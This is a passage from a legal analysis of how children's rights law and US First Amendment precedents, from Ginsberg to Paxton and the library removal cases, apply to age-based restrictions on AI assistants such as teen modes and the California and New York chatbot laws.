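The Convention mainly provides a procedure for weighing competing interests, but some policies still fail it. A government cannot treat a subject as harmful merely because it disapproves of a group of people, or restrict information under a rule it has not published. It would also struggle to defend a ban that ignores differences between services and between children. These limits rule out Hungary's law and probably any law that kept minors from assistants altogether. They don't settle whether a thirteen-year-old should learn how people take ketamine, or how graphic an account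 of a massacre should be. Two governments could follow the procedure honestly and disagree, and *Handyside* suggests that judges in Strasbourg might accept both answers.

A company that adopted the procedure voluntarily would have to write down the purpose of each restriction, look for a milder alternative and tell teenagers about the restriction. It would also have to ask for their views, since Article 12 gives them a say. OpenAI partly meets these requirements by publishing its principles and promising to be open with teenagers, but its previews for outside experts do not replace consulting teenagers.

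OpenAI's principles account less well for children's evolving capacities, because the same set covers everyone from 13 to 17. A thirteen-year-old and a seventeen-year-old differ more in reasoning than a seventeen-year-old and an adult do. OpenAI could write separate rules for younger and older teenagers, but it would then need to know each user's age more precisely. That could mean collecting more information about children, and both Article 16 and the Committee's advice to gather as little data as possible weigh against doing so.

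## What US constitutional law lets a state keep from minors

American judges first ask whether the First Amendment protects the restricted material for the person who wants it, whereas the Convention on the Rights of the Child would have them start by weighing the child's interests against one another. The answer largely determines how strong the state's reasons must be. Under this approach, a sixteen-year-old has a claim to most of the information an adult may have, with sexual material as the main exception. This claim holds only against the government, and courts apply different rules when the government itself runs the library or school.

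### Three levels of scrutiny

Courts judge restrictions on speech by one of three tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Under strict scrutiny, which laws rarely survive, the government must prove that a law serves a compelling interest by the means that restrict speech least. Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must serve an important interest and not be substantially broader than necessary. Under rational-basis review, which laws rarely fail, the law needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

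Courts usually choose the test based on whether a law is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the subject or message of the speech. A ban on political posters normally faces strict scrutiny, while a ban on all posters above a certain size normally faces intermediate scrutiny. The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech, such as obscenity and fraud, and a state that restricts only those needs little justification. Much of the litigation over teenagers and the internet is therefore about which test to use.

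### Sexual material from *Ginsberg* to *Reno*

In 1965 Sam Ginsberg sold "girlie" magazines to a 16-year-old boy at his luncheonette on Long Island. New York convicted him under a law against selling anyone under 17 sexual material that was harmful to minors, although an adult could legally have bought the same magazines.

In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for selling sexual magazines to a minor. It held that the state had an independent interest in young people's welfare and an interest in supporting parents, who could still buy the magazines for their children. The Court acknowledged that researchers had not shown that such magazines harm minors, but it required only that the legislature could rationally believe they do.

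A state may keep sexual material from minors if it is "obscene as to minors." The current test adapts the adult definition of obscenity to minors. The material must appeal to a prurient interest in sex, which roughly means a shameful or morbid one. It must also be patently offensive for minors and, taken as a whole, lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. A plain explanation of how condoms work does not come close to meeting that test.

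*Erznoznik v. City of Jacksonville* (1975) shows how narrow the exception is. Jacksonville, Florida, barred drive-in cinemas from showing any film with nudity if the screen was visible from the street, and it prosecuted a manager over an R-rated comedy. The city argued that the rule protected children, but the Court struck it down because it covered all nudity, including a baby's bottom or the body of a war victim, and most nudity is not obscene even for minors. The Court said that government may bar protected material from the young "only in relatively narrow and well-defined circumstances", and that thinking an idea unsuitable for them is not reason enough.

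Online, protecting minors also affects adults, because a website's operator cannot see who is visiting. In *Butler v. Michigan* (1957), the Court held that a state may not ban a book for everyone because it might corrupt the young. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), it applied similar reasoning to a federal law and held that the law failed strict scrutiny. The law made it a crime to send or display "indecent" or "patently offensive" material online where minors could get it, with no exception for material of serious value. The Court noted that a parent who emailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could go to prison. Websites that checked ages had a defence, but most non-commercial sites could not afford the checks, so the law would have silenced a lot of speech between adults.

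Congress tried again with a law limited to commercial sites and to material harmful to minors. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Court held that this law was probably unconstitutional too, because filtering software that families could install would burden adults less and might work better.

### Violent video games in *Brown*

In 2005 California tried to extend *Ginsberg* to violence. It banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors and borrowed wording from obscenity law, including an exception for games with serious value for minors.

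In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to strike down California's ban on selling or renting violent video games to minors. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a state cannot create a new category of speech that is unprotected only for children. He found no American tradition of keeping violent stories from children, and cited the Grimms' tale in which Hansel and Gretel bake their captor in an oven.

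The ban therefore faced strict scrutiny, and California's evidence was too weak. The studies it cited showed at most small correlations, such as children making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. The psychologist whose research it relied on had found similar effects from cartoons. California also had not restricted other violent media, and it let any parent, aunt or uncle give a child the games.

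*Ginsberg* and *Brown* set very different standards of evidence. Under *Ginsberg*, a state needs only a rational belief that pornography could hurt a fifteen-year-old to keep it from her, but under *Brown*, to keep her from reading about drugs, suicide or religion, it must show a real problem and prove that restricting speech is necessary to solve it.

In *Brown*, Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, left some room for treating new technology differently. He agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague, and he warned against assuming that interactive games affect children as books do. Scalia thought interactivity was nothing new, since good stories have always drawn readers in. A state defending a rule about chatbots could cite Alito's opinion, although it does not bind lower courts.

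### Why *Paxton* used intermediate scrutiny

A 2023 Texas law requires a commercial website to check that its visitors are at least 18 if more than a third of the site's material is obscene as to minors. Sites may use government identification or transaction records to check ages. A pornography trade association sued, arguing that the checks burden adults who have a right to the material. The Supreme Court upheld the law 6–3 in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025).

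Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, started from *Ginsberg*, under which a state may keep this material from minors. He reasoned that the power to set an age limit includes the ordinary means of enforcing it, so a state can require websites to ask for identification, as shops that sell pornography do. Adults have a right to the material, but they "have no First Amendment right to avoid age verification". Thomas concluded that intermediate scrutiny applied because the law mainly regulated unprotected speech and burdened adults' protected speech only incidentally.

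He also gave practical reasons for applying intermediate scrutiny. Strict scrutiny would have put long-accepted identity checks in shops at risk, and rational-basis review would have ignored the burden on adults. He distinguished *Reno* and *Ashcroft* on the ground that the laws in those cases banned the speech for adults too and allowed age checks only as a defence. Under intermediate scrutiny, Texas did not have to show that filters would work less well than age checks, the point on which the government had lost in *Ashcroft*.

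Justice Elena Kagan agreed in dissent that states may keep pornography from minors, and she thought the Texas law might pass strict scrutiny. But according to SCOTUSblog, she argued that the Court had to apply that test because the law makes it harder for adults to see speech they have a right to see, and does so because of the speech's content. Adults may avoid a pornographic site that requires their names because they worry that it will sell their details or that hackers will steal them.

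Lawyers disagree about how far *Paxton* extends. An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton*, argues that it cannot extend beyond sexual material, because no other kind of speech is protected for adults and unprotected for minors. If Texas demanded identification from anyone buying a violent video game, it could not call the burden on adults incidental, because under *Brown* minors may buy the game too. An analysis from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was less confident, warning that the majority had invented a way around strict scrutiny that could erode free speech unless lower courts confined the decision to its facts.

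The Harvard comment has the better reading of the majority's logic, but judges have already used the decision elsewhere. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal appeals court cited *Paxton* when it upheld a state law that bars doctors from referring minors for gender transition procedures. The court said the law regulated conduct and affected speech only incidentally. A state could describe a rule about chatbot design in much the same way.

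### Disagreement over social media laws

Several states have restricted minors' access to social media as a whole, and courts disagree about whether they can. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok, has challenged many of these laws, and by mid-2025 judges had blocked nearly all of the ones it challenged.

A 2023 Ohio law requires social media companies to get a parent's consent before a child under 16 can open an account. A federal judge permanently blocked the law in 2025, but the Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision by two votes to one on 18 June 2026 in *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026). ABC News' *Court orders Ohio restrictions on kids’ use of social media restored* (2026) described the ruling as a blow to NetChoice after its victories in other states.

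The three judges wrote three opinions, and no two of them agreed that the law satisfies the First Amendment:

- Judge Eric Clay applied strict scrutiny and found that the law passed.
- Judge Kevin Ritz applied strict scrutiny and found that it failed.
- Judge Alice Batchelder doubted that strict scrutiny was the right test, but did not decide. She ruled against NetChoice because anyone who attacks a whole statute must first work through everything it covers, and NetChoice had not done so.

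Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice could not sue on behalf of its members' young users, because the companies profit from keeping children online. Other courts have allowed it to. If more courts follow the Sixth Circuit, teenagers may have to bring some of these cases themselves.

Clay distinguished *Brown* on the grounds that Ohio did not choose which ideas children may see and had better evidence of harm than California had. For that evidence, he relied on the US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media and young people's mental health. Masnick, writing on the technology blog Techdirt, objected that the advisory itself says it lacks proof of cause. The advisory does say that most of the research is correlational, but it also cites a study of Facebook's staggered rollout at American colleges, which found increases of 9% in depression and 12% in anxiety over baseline. That study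 comes closer to showing cause than anything California offered in *Brown*, though its subjects were college students, who were older than the children Ohio wants to protect.

Ritz's stronger objection was about tailoring. A parent consents once, and the child can use the service without further supervision, so he could not see how consent would prevent depression or lost sleep. He also quoted the trial judge's comparison with a state that worried about a library's adult section and decided to "ban children from the library altogether absent a permission slip".

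Even Clay wrote that parental consent requirements would not always be narrowly tailored, and that he was not endorsing a state's power to censor information about American history or medical services. His opinion would give little support to an Ohio law that made teenagers get a parent's permission to ask ChatGPT about contraception.

Other courts have split over state limits on minors' social media use. Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day for children under 16. A federal judge blocked enforcement on 27 February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect (Kalau, *A federal judge temporarily blocked enforcement of Virginia's one-hour default limit*, 2026). That order is preliminary, and Virginia appealed to the Fourth Circuit. In June 2026 a judge in Nebraska blocked age verification and parental consent requirements but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor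 a child's account (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026). The Eleventh Circuit, by contrast, let Florida enforce its restrictions on younger teenagers' accounts while a challenge continued.

The Supreme Court has acted only on emergency requests. In August 2025 it let Mississippi enforce a parental consent law during an appeal, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote separately that the law was probably unconstitutional. On 6 July 2026 it let Texas enforce a law that requires app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads most apps. NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026) reported that the order was unsigned and gave no reasons, and the suits continue in the lower courts. The order therefore gives other judges little guidance on the constitutional question, but for now a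 teenager in Texas may need a parent's permission to install an AI assistant.

NetChoice is preparing to ask the Supreme Court to review the Ohio decision, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* (Calvert, 2026) argues that the decision should be reversed. If the Court takes the case, it could decide whether a state may require parental consent for a general service full of lawful speech.

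### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

These precedents protect a teenager's access to an AI assistant only if restricting its output restricts somebody's speech, and courts have not settled that. Judge Anne Conway left the question open in her May 2025 ruling in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech. She let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas expressed in it. The parties settled before she revisited the question, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts.

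A company can argue that its assistant's answers are its own expression. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media companies express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts under their own content rules. People at OpenAI wrote the Model Spec, so the company has a reasonable case that ChatGPT's answers reflect human choices. But companies may hesitate to make this argument in court, because claiming an answer as their own speech will make it harder to deny responsibility when that answer hurts a child.

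Users can invoke their right to receive information, and Conway let Character.AI rely on that right. In *Lamont*, the addressees who wanted foreign political mail won, and the Court did not have to decide whether the foreign publishers had First Amendment rights. A girl who asks ChatGPT about her medication could similarly argue that her interest in the answer matters, regardless of who or what counts as the speaker. But earlier cases assumed that there was a willing human speaker somewhere.

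States can reply that some output only reflects the user. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused in August 2026 to block California's law on addictive social media feeds. The judge reasoned that a feed personalised for a minor is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech. The Supreme Court had left open in *Moody* how to treat algorithms that respond only to what users do. In a separate opinion in that case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company is expressing anything when it leaves decisions about content to an AI system.

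An assistant's explanation of how vaccines work depends on how its developers trained it and on what human authors wrote. When it agrees with whatever a lonely boy has just said, it is more like a social media feed that responds to a user's behavior. A court could hold that the explanation is speech and the flattery is not, which would give states more freedom to restrict companion features than information. No precedent requires this distinction, and it would be hard to apply to a reply that both explains and flatters.

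Later cases involving AI companies have not had to settle the question. In September 2026 a federal judge refused a request by Elon Musk's company xAI to block Minnesota's ban on technology that makes fake nude images of people. He found that the balance of interests heavily favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticised him for counting against xAI the nearly three months it had waited to sue. A judge can refuse an injunction on either ground without deciding whether an AI's output is speech.

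Suits against OpenAI may make the law clearer. Florida's attorney general has sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. If OpenAI argues that ChatGPT's answers are protected speech, a judge may have to decide whether they are. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a model and legislators a list of things to prohibit.

### The California and New York laws

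Courts have had little time to consider SB 1119 and S.9051-B, which are only weeks or months old. *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (Dickerson, 2026) reports that NetChoice sued New York in November over the SAFE for Kids Act, but that act concerns social media, not chatbots. We can therefore mostly only predict how the chatbot laws would fare in court, though precedent settles a few points.

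California can bar chatbots from engaging in obscene matter with a child, because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity even for adults. Both states can probably require an assistant to tell users that it is an AI, because courts are fairly lenient when government makes a business disclose a plain and undisputed fact. They are stricter about disputed claims. The lower courts struck down a separate part of the Texas pornography law that required sites to warn about pornography's health effects, and that part has not been reinstated.

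If an assistant's answers count as speech, neither state could forbid it from explaining contraception, homosexuality or the effects of drugs to minors. *Erznoznik* and *Brown* leave almost no room for such a rule. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Court struck down a federal ban on mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives, partly because the ban kept useful information from parents trying to educate their children. The law supports the librarians' view more than the protective one, even though the Court accepts that minors have weaker rights than adults.

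The rules on companion features are harder to classify. New York and California call them rules about features, which suggests they regulate product design. But a rule about whether the assistant expressed romantic interest looks content-based, because an enforcer has to judge the meaning of what the assistant wrote. A limit on notifications or a compulsory break is closer to pure design regulation, because it applies whatever the assistant says.

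States can defend some of these rules well. When a chatbot tells a child it is human, it makes a false statement for a business that profits from her attention, and the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Sexual roleplay with a 14-year-old will often be obscene as to minors. A rule restricting romantic talk that is neither sexual nor deceptive might have to satisfy strict scrutiny. The state would have a compelling interest in preventing suicides, and the rule would be narrow and keep no facts from anyone. But the state's evidence would be weak, because *Brown* requires more than correlations, and research on chatbots and teenagers has so far produced little else. A judge might still uphold the rule, particularly a judge who shares Alito's view of interactive media.

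Some of New York's other clauses look more vulnerable:

- The ban on personal opinions covers harmless remarks about a poem, and the state would struggle to show that those endanger anyone.
- The ban on posing as a human character, read literally, restricts interactive fiction, which *Brown* protects for minors.
- The ban on describing sexually explicit conduct has no exception for material with serious value for minors. The lack of such an exception counted against the law in *Reno*.
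- The ban on outputs that "facilitate" drug use is open to a vagueness challenge, and courts judge vague laws more strictly when they restrict speech.

New York might persuade a court to read these clauses narrowly. If it fails, the court could block some of them and leave the rest in force, as the judge did with Nebraska's social media law.

California's two-hour daily limit may be its provision most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. It closely resembles Virginia's one-hour limit, because both apply to every subject unless a parent changes the setting. A court that applied strict scrutiny would ask whether a less restrictive rule would work, such as a limit that stays off until a parent turns it on. California could argue that time with a chatbot carries risks that reading other people's posts does not, and the Fourth Circuit may yet side with Virginia. Its decision would not bind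 judges in California, but they would probably consider it.

Exemptions can also make a law easier to challenge. Clay and Ritz agreed that Ohio's law was content-based, partly because it exempted sites where people only comment on news. A challenger could argue that New York's law also treats speech differently according to its subject, because it exempts specialised research and technical assistants. The Supreme Court weakened that argument in *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), holding that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it.

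### Adults who must prove their age

If adults in New York object to proving their age to get the full assistant, the state will want to rely on *Paxton*, in which adults lost a similar challenge. But Texas required age checks to keep minors from material they had no right to see. Most of what New York restricts is not obscene as to minors, so if it counts as speech, the reasoning in *Paxton* does not cover it and the state may face strict scrutiny. If a court instead treats companion features as product design, adults will have a weaker case, because the state can require age checks for many products.

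New York's law burdens adults less than Texas's in one respect, because adults can still use the assistant without identifying themselves. An adult who refuses to prove their age can get a full answer about tax law, but if they ask how to take a drug more safely, they may get the answer the state thinks fit for a child. That is close to what the Court disapproved of in *Butler*. The law also requires companies to offer a more private way to prove age, which should help the state show that it tried to limit the burden.

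Any challenge will involve privacy. FIRE's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost*, a summary by a free speech group that filed a brief in the case, points out that Ohio's law is about children under 16 but makes every user prove their age. NetChoice makes the same complaint about Vermont's design law, which is due to take effect at the start of 2027 and requires "proportionate" age assurance without clearly defining it. The group says companies would have to collect sensitive information from everyone (Sugue, 2026, *NetChoice sues Vermont over age code law*). The majority in *Paxton* gave privacy concerns little weight, but people tell an assistant far more about themselves than they tell a pornographic website. For example, a woman who asks ChatGPT about leaving a violent husband has a stronger reason than most to stay anonymous.

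Because California relies on age signals from devices and app stores, an adult there may not have to give the chatbot company any documents. Much of the constitutional argument is therefore about app store laws instead, including the Texas law that the Supreme Court has allowed to take effect for now.

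## What library removal cases decided about withholding books

A state that bans shops from selling a novel to a sixteen-year-old must justify the ban under the tests for restricting private speech. But judges disagree about whether the First Amendment protects a student's access to the same novel at all when a school board removes it from its own library. A student who challenged her public school's rules for an AI assistant would face the same disagreement.

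### *Board of Education v. Pico*

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982). In 1975, three members of the school board in Island Trees, New York, got a list of objectionable books at a conservative parents' group's conference. The board found eleven of the books in its schools, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* and Richard Wright's *Black Boy*, and had them removed. In a press release, it called them "anti-American, anti-Christian, anti-Sem[i]tic, and just plain filthy".

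The board then asked four parents and four staff members to judge the books by their educational suitability, good taste, relevance and fit with the pupils' ages. This committee recommended keeping five without restriction. The board mostly ignored the committee's advice, returning one book to the open shelves, allowing *Black Boy* only with a parent's approval and banning the other nine.

Five pupils sued. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that their case should go to trial, but the majority did not agree on why. Justice William Brennan, writing for himself and two other justices, said that pupils have a right to receive information and that this right extends to the school library. Justice Harry Blackmun joined most of Brennan's opinion but not that part. He thought the real wrong was a school's attempt to suppress ideas. Justice Byron White wanted a trial to establish the facts before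 the Court discussed the First Amendment.

Brennan's test depends on the board's motive. Boards may not remove books "simply because they dislike the ideas contained in those books", as when a board of Democrats removes every book by Republicans. They may remove a book because it is pervasively vulgar or educationally unsuitable. Brennan limited the test to library removals and left boards more freedom over what they buy and what they teach in class.

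The test is hard to apply, because a board that dislikes a book's ideas can easily call the book unsuitable. The board's conduct may reveal its motive. A board that announces its verdict first, then appoints a committee and overrules it, seems to have decided for reasons other than suitability. No court ever determined the Island Trees board's motive, because the board voted to return the books less than two months after the ruling.

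No opinion in *Pico* had a majority on the First Amendment, but most courts and legal experts believe the case limits schools to some extent, according to Education Week (2025). The principals' association NASSP puts Brennan's rule in practical terms for its members in *Legal Matters* (2022): a board may remove a book for pervasive vulgarity, but not because it offends board members' personal taste.

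### *Little v. Llano County*

The strongest challenge to that reading came from a case about a public library in Llano County, Texas. After residents complained, the county's commissioners had 17 books removed. Seven were picture books, such as *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. The others included a sex education book for children of 10 and over, a transgender teenager's memoir, and Isabel Wilkerson's *Caste*, a history of American racism written for adults. Officials said they had been weeding, which is how librarians routinely discard worn, outdated or unread books.

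Seven library users sued in 2022, and a federal judge ordered the county to put all 17 books back. On appeal, one judge on a three-judge panel would have restored all 17, one only eight, and one none, so the panel narrowed the order to eight books. The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, then reheard the case and ruled for the county by ten votes to seven on 23 May 2025.

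The Fifth Circuit's *Little v. Llano County* (2025) gives two separate grounds. All ten judges in the majority accepted the first, that nobody can use the right to receive information to challenge a library's choice of books. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan reasoned that the precedents, such as *Lamont*, stop the government from blocking speech between private people but do not oblige it to supply information itself. He added that a reader who could sue over a removed book could also sue over one the library never bought, and that a ban on removing books for their viewpoint would force librarians to keep a former Klansman's racist tract. He concluded from the three judges' disagreement over the 17 books that Brennan's test did not work. He also noted that readers could still buy the books or borrow them elsewhere.

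Only seven of the ten judges accepted the second ground, that a library's collection is government speech. On this theory, a library is like a museum. By choosing books, it tells the public that they are worth reading, even if it does not endorse everything in them. The Free Speech Clause does not restrict what the government says, so readers who dislike the library's choices must complain to officials or vote them out.

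Only seven of the 17 judges accepted the government speech theory, so the full court did not adopt it. Both The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, and the law firm Cahill's *Fifth Circuit Holds That Government Speech Doctrine Applies* (2025) wrongly attribute it to the court as a whole. The difference could matter to publishers and authors, who can sue over their own speech instead of a reader's right to receive it. The first ground does not directly answer such a claim, but the government speech theory would defeat it.

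Judge Stephen Higginson, dissenting for seven judges, argued that the readers were claiming "a negative right against government censorship", not demanding that the county provide any particular book. In his view, the county violated that right when it removed books it already had because officials disliked them. Judge James Ho, who agreed with Duncan, replied that the Constitution forbids an agency to refuse to hire people because of their race, even if it never fires anyone for that reason. He thought that if viewpoint discrimination is wrong when a library removes books, it must also be wrong when a library buys them.

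Ho's argument is logical, but declining to buy a book is weaker evidence of motive than removing one. Every library fails to buy most of the books in print, usually for lack of money or space, so a judge can infer very little from a missing book. When officials respond to a complaint about a book's ideas by removing it, their motive is much easier to see.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in December 2025, which does not mean it agreed with the ruling. The ruling binds federal courts only in the Fifth Circuit's three states. The Fifth Circuit also overruled its own 1995 decision letting pupils challenge removals from school libraries, so pupils in those states have lost that claim too.

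### Rulings in other states and on military bases

Iowa's 2023 law, SF 496, bars school libraries from holding books that describe sex acts, whether the student is five or eighteen. In August 2024 the Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa, Arkansas and five other states, lifted the order blocking the law but rejected the state's claim that removing library books is government speech (Authors Guild, 2024). The judges reasoned that if the state were speaking through a library's books, it would constantly contradict itself. Duncan later answered that the library conveys its message by choosing which books to hold.

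After the trial judge blocked the law again, a different Eighth Circuit panel lifted his orders on 6 April 2026. This panel classed the choice of school library books as school-sponsored speech, a category from the 1988 Supreme Court case *Hazelwood School District v. Kuhlmeier*, in which a principal cut two pages from a student newspaper. Schools may control such speech for legitimate teaching reasons, a standard much easier for them to meet than Brennan's. The panel also cited *Llano* (Little Village, 2026). The publishers and students asked the full court to rehear the case (op de Beeck, 2026).

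Florida's HB 1069, a 2023 law, requires schools to remove a book immediately, pending review, if a parent objects that it describes sexual content. Two federal judges in the state reached opposite results within weeks of each other. In August 2025, Judge Carlos Mendoza ruled for publishers who had challenged the law, noting evidence that it had led to the removal of many books that were not obscene (Publishers Weekly's *Freedom to Read Advocates Cheer Decision in PRH v. Gibson*). In September, Judge Allen Winsor held that Escambia County's removal of *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins who raise a chick, was government speech (The Capitolist's *Florida book ban challenge lawsuits reach appellate courts*).

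Both disputes went to the Eleventh Circuit. At a hearing on 22 April 2026, judges asked about the limits of Florida's government speech argument. The state answered that a school library could lawfully stock only Republican authors, which is Brennan's example with the parties reversed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026). Two judges also hinted that *Hazelwood* might not fit library books, according to Caulder's *11th Circ. Mulls Whether High Court Ruling Backs Book Ban* (2026), so the court may disagree with the Eighth Circuit.

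The Eleventh Circuit does not appear to have ruled on either question yet, but in October 2026 it held that school board members are doing administrative work when they remove library books, so lawyers can question them under oath (Waagmeester, 2026, *School board members can be deposed for removing library books*). Readers who sue and have to prove a bad motive will need that testimony.

In 2025 a federal judge ordered Colorado's Elizabeth School District to return 19 books to its libraries, after finding that the board had probably removed them because it disagreed with their viewpoints. The district appealed but withdrew the appeal three days before the hearing. The Tenth Circuit judges, who had already studied the case, wrote in *Crookshanks v. Elizabeth School District* (2026) that the late withdrawal was "not well-taken". The case went back for trial (ACLU of Colorado (2026)), and the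 Tenth Circuit has not yet said whether it agrees with *Llano*.

**Defense Department schools.** The Defense Department runs schools for military families, and in 2025 it removed nearly 600 titles from the schools' libraries to carry out President Trump's executive orders on race and gender. Twelve pupils at five schools in Virginia, Kentucky, Italy and Japan sued, the youngest in pre-kindergarten. In October 2025, Judge Patricia Tolliver Giles rejected the government speech defence and ordered the department to return the books, but only at those five schools (Publishers Weekly's *Virginia District Judge Orders DoDEA to Restore School Books* (2025)). Both sides appealed to the Fourth Circuit (Tan, Moore and Hayes's *E.K. v. Department of Defense Education Activity* (2025)). Military families move often, and the judge has since extended her order to any other department school the twelve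 pupils transfer to (Law360's *DOD Book Ban Injunction Will Follow Transferring Students*).

Courts disagree about whether readers have a First Amendment claim when the government removes a book from its own libraries. In the Fifth Circuit, they have none. The trial judges in the Colorado and Virginia cases think readers do have a claim and that officials' motives can decide it. The Eighth Circuit allows a claim, but readers will rarely win it.

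### Books kept in the library but away from children

A teen mode rarely removes information for everyone, so the closest library cases are those where officials kept a book but made it harder for children to get.

In 1999 the city council of Wichita Falls, Texas, passed a resolution requiring the public library to move a children's book to the adult section if 300 cardholders signed a petition against it. People soon petitioned against *Heather Has Two Mommies* and *Daddy's Roommate*, two picture books about children with gay parents. The city argued that it had banned nothing, since anyone could still borrow the books.

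In *Sund v. City of Wichita Falls* (2000), a federal judge struck down the resolution. He found that moving the books burdened readers' rights, because children and parents browsing the children's shelves would no longer come across them. The books were not obscene as to minors, and the petitioners objected to their message. He also faulted the council for letting any 300 people decide without a standard to apply.

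Three years later, *Counts v. Cedarville School District* (2003) addressed a restriction on the Harry Potter novels. An Arkansas school board had voted three to two to take them off the open library shelves and require a parent's signed permission to borrow them. Board members worried that the books encouraged disobedience and witchcraft. The parents of Dakota Counts, a primary school pupil, approved of the books, so she could have borrowed them with a note. A federal judge still found that the restriction burdened her rights, because she would have to ask for a book her school had marked as dangerous and could not simply take it off the shelf and look through it. The board had no evidence that the novels had caused any trouble at school, and the judge ordered them back to the open shelves.

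In *Counts*, the judge objected to requiring a parent's signature when the board's only reason was its dislike of the books' ideas, even though Dakota's parents were willing to sign. The ruling is a problem for the view that a parental override makes a restrictive default acceptable.

Crawford County, also in Arkansas, adopted a similar policy more recently. Its public libraries moved every book with gay or transgender themes from their children's sections to a new "social section" and put a prominent coloured label on each. A federal judge permanently barred the policy in September 2024.

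Arkansas's Act 372, passed in 2023, is broader. Legislators amended the bill so that officials would move challenged books to an area closed to minors instead of removing them (Arkansas Advocate's *Appeals court allows Arkansas to enforce law restricting library materials* (2026)). One section makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in jail, to knowingly provide a minor with sexual material harmful to minors. Another requires public libraries to adopt procedures for challenges to their books. A trial judge blocked both sections before they took effect, but the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision on 30 July in *Fayetteville Public Library v. Murray* (2026).

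Two of the three appeals judges mostly avoided the constitutional question. They held that the library users could not yet challenge the procedures, because no library had used them to move a book. The challenge to the criminal section failed because the libraries and bookshops had not shown how many of its applications would be unlawful and how many lawful. Someone prosecuted over a particular book could still raise the First Amendment.

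Chief Judge Steven Colloton agreed with the result but thought the libraries had given enough evidence. Arkansas's supreme court had ruled in 2004 that material counts as harmful to minors if it would harm any of them, including the youngest. The libraries had listed dozens of books that were too explicit for small children but lawful for older teenagers. Colloton wrote that the law would seem to restrict too much if a seventeen-year-old had a right to browse freely. He concluded that she had no such right, citing *Llano*. A library could therefore put books in a separate section "to shield younger minors from harm".

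His opinion describes how a rule for all minors that protects the youngest will also keep seventeen-year-olds from some material that is unsuitable only for seven-year-olds. Teen modes share this problem, though the age gap is smaller under OpenAI's teenage rules, which start at 13.

On 10 August 2026, the formal order putting the ruling into effect had not yet been issued, and Arkansas library directors still had several unanswered questions about how to enforce the law (Vrbin, 2026, *Arkansas librarians grapple with enforcing book restriction law after court ruling*). In November the state approved new library rules, which Albanese (2026) called controversial in *The Queue*.

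*Sund* and *Counts* are now weaker precedents. *Sund* came from Texas and relied on a reader's right that the Fifth Circuit no longer recognises in libraries, although the judge's criticism of government by petition may survive. Under the Eighth Circuit's Iowa ruling, the Cedarville board in *Counts* would need only a legitimate teaching reason for its restriction, though fear of witchcraft might still not qualify. Neither appeals court has approved moving a book simply because officials disapprove of gay parents, but under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, doing so would not violate the right to free speech.

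### A school assistant that will not discuss a removed novel

Suppose a public high school removes Khaled Hosseini's *The Kite Runner* from its library because of a rape scene, then instructs its pupils' AI assistant not to discuss the novel. No court appears to have decided such a case, and the library rulings suggest different answers.

| Line of reasoning | Main support | May the school block the novel? |
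|---|---|---|
| *Pico* plurality | Trial judges in Colorado and Virginia | Yes, if the novel is unsuitable; no, if the school dislikes its ideas |
| School-sponsored speech | Eighth Circuit | Yes, for a legitimate teaching reason |
| No right to receive library books | Ten Fifth Circuit judges | Yes; pupils have no right to receive it from the school |
| Government speech | Seven Fifth Circuit judges; one Florida trial judge | Yes, for almost any reason |

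How *Pico* applies to an AI assistant would depend largely on how pupils use it. Brennan's test protects the library as a place where pupils choose what to read. An assistant they can ask about anything resembles a library, but one that a teacher uses to deliver set lessons is closer to the curriculum, where schools have more control.

The breadth of the block would matter too. A rape scene may be a good reason for the assistant not to reproduce or describe that scene for a fourteen-year-old, but it is a poor reason to refuse to say who wrote the novel or what it shows about Afghanistan. A librarian can still talk about a book that has been removed, so an assistant that will not mention the novel withholds more than removal does. A judge examining the school's motive could reasonably treat so broad a block as evidence that the school wanted to suppress the book's ideas.

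The school also could not easily say that it had merely chosen not to buy something. A general assistant can already discuss *The Kite Runner*, so the school has to add an instruction to stop it. Allowing the discussion takes up no shelf space and costs almost nothing extra. Someone who accepts Higginson's distinction between buying and removing would probably call the instruction a removal.

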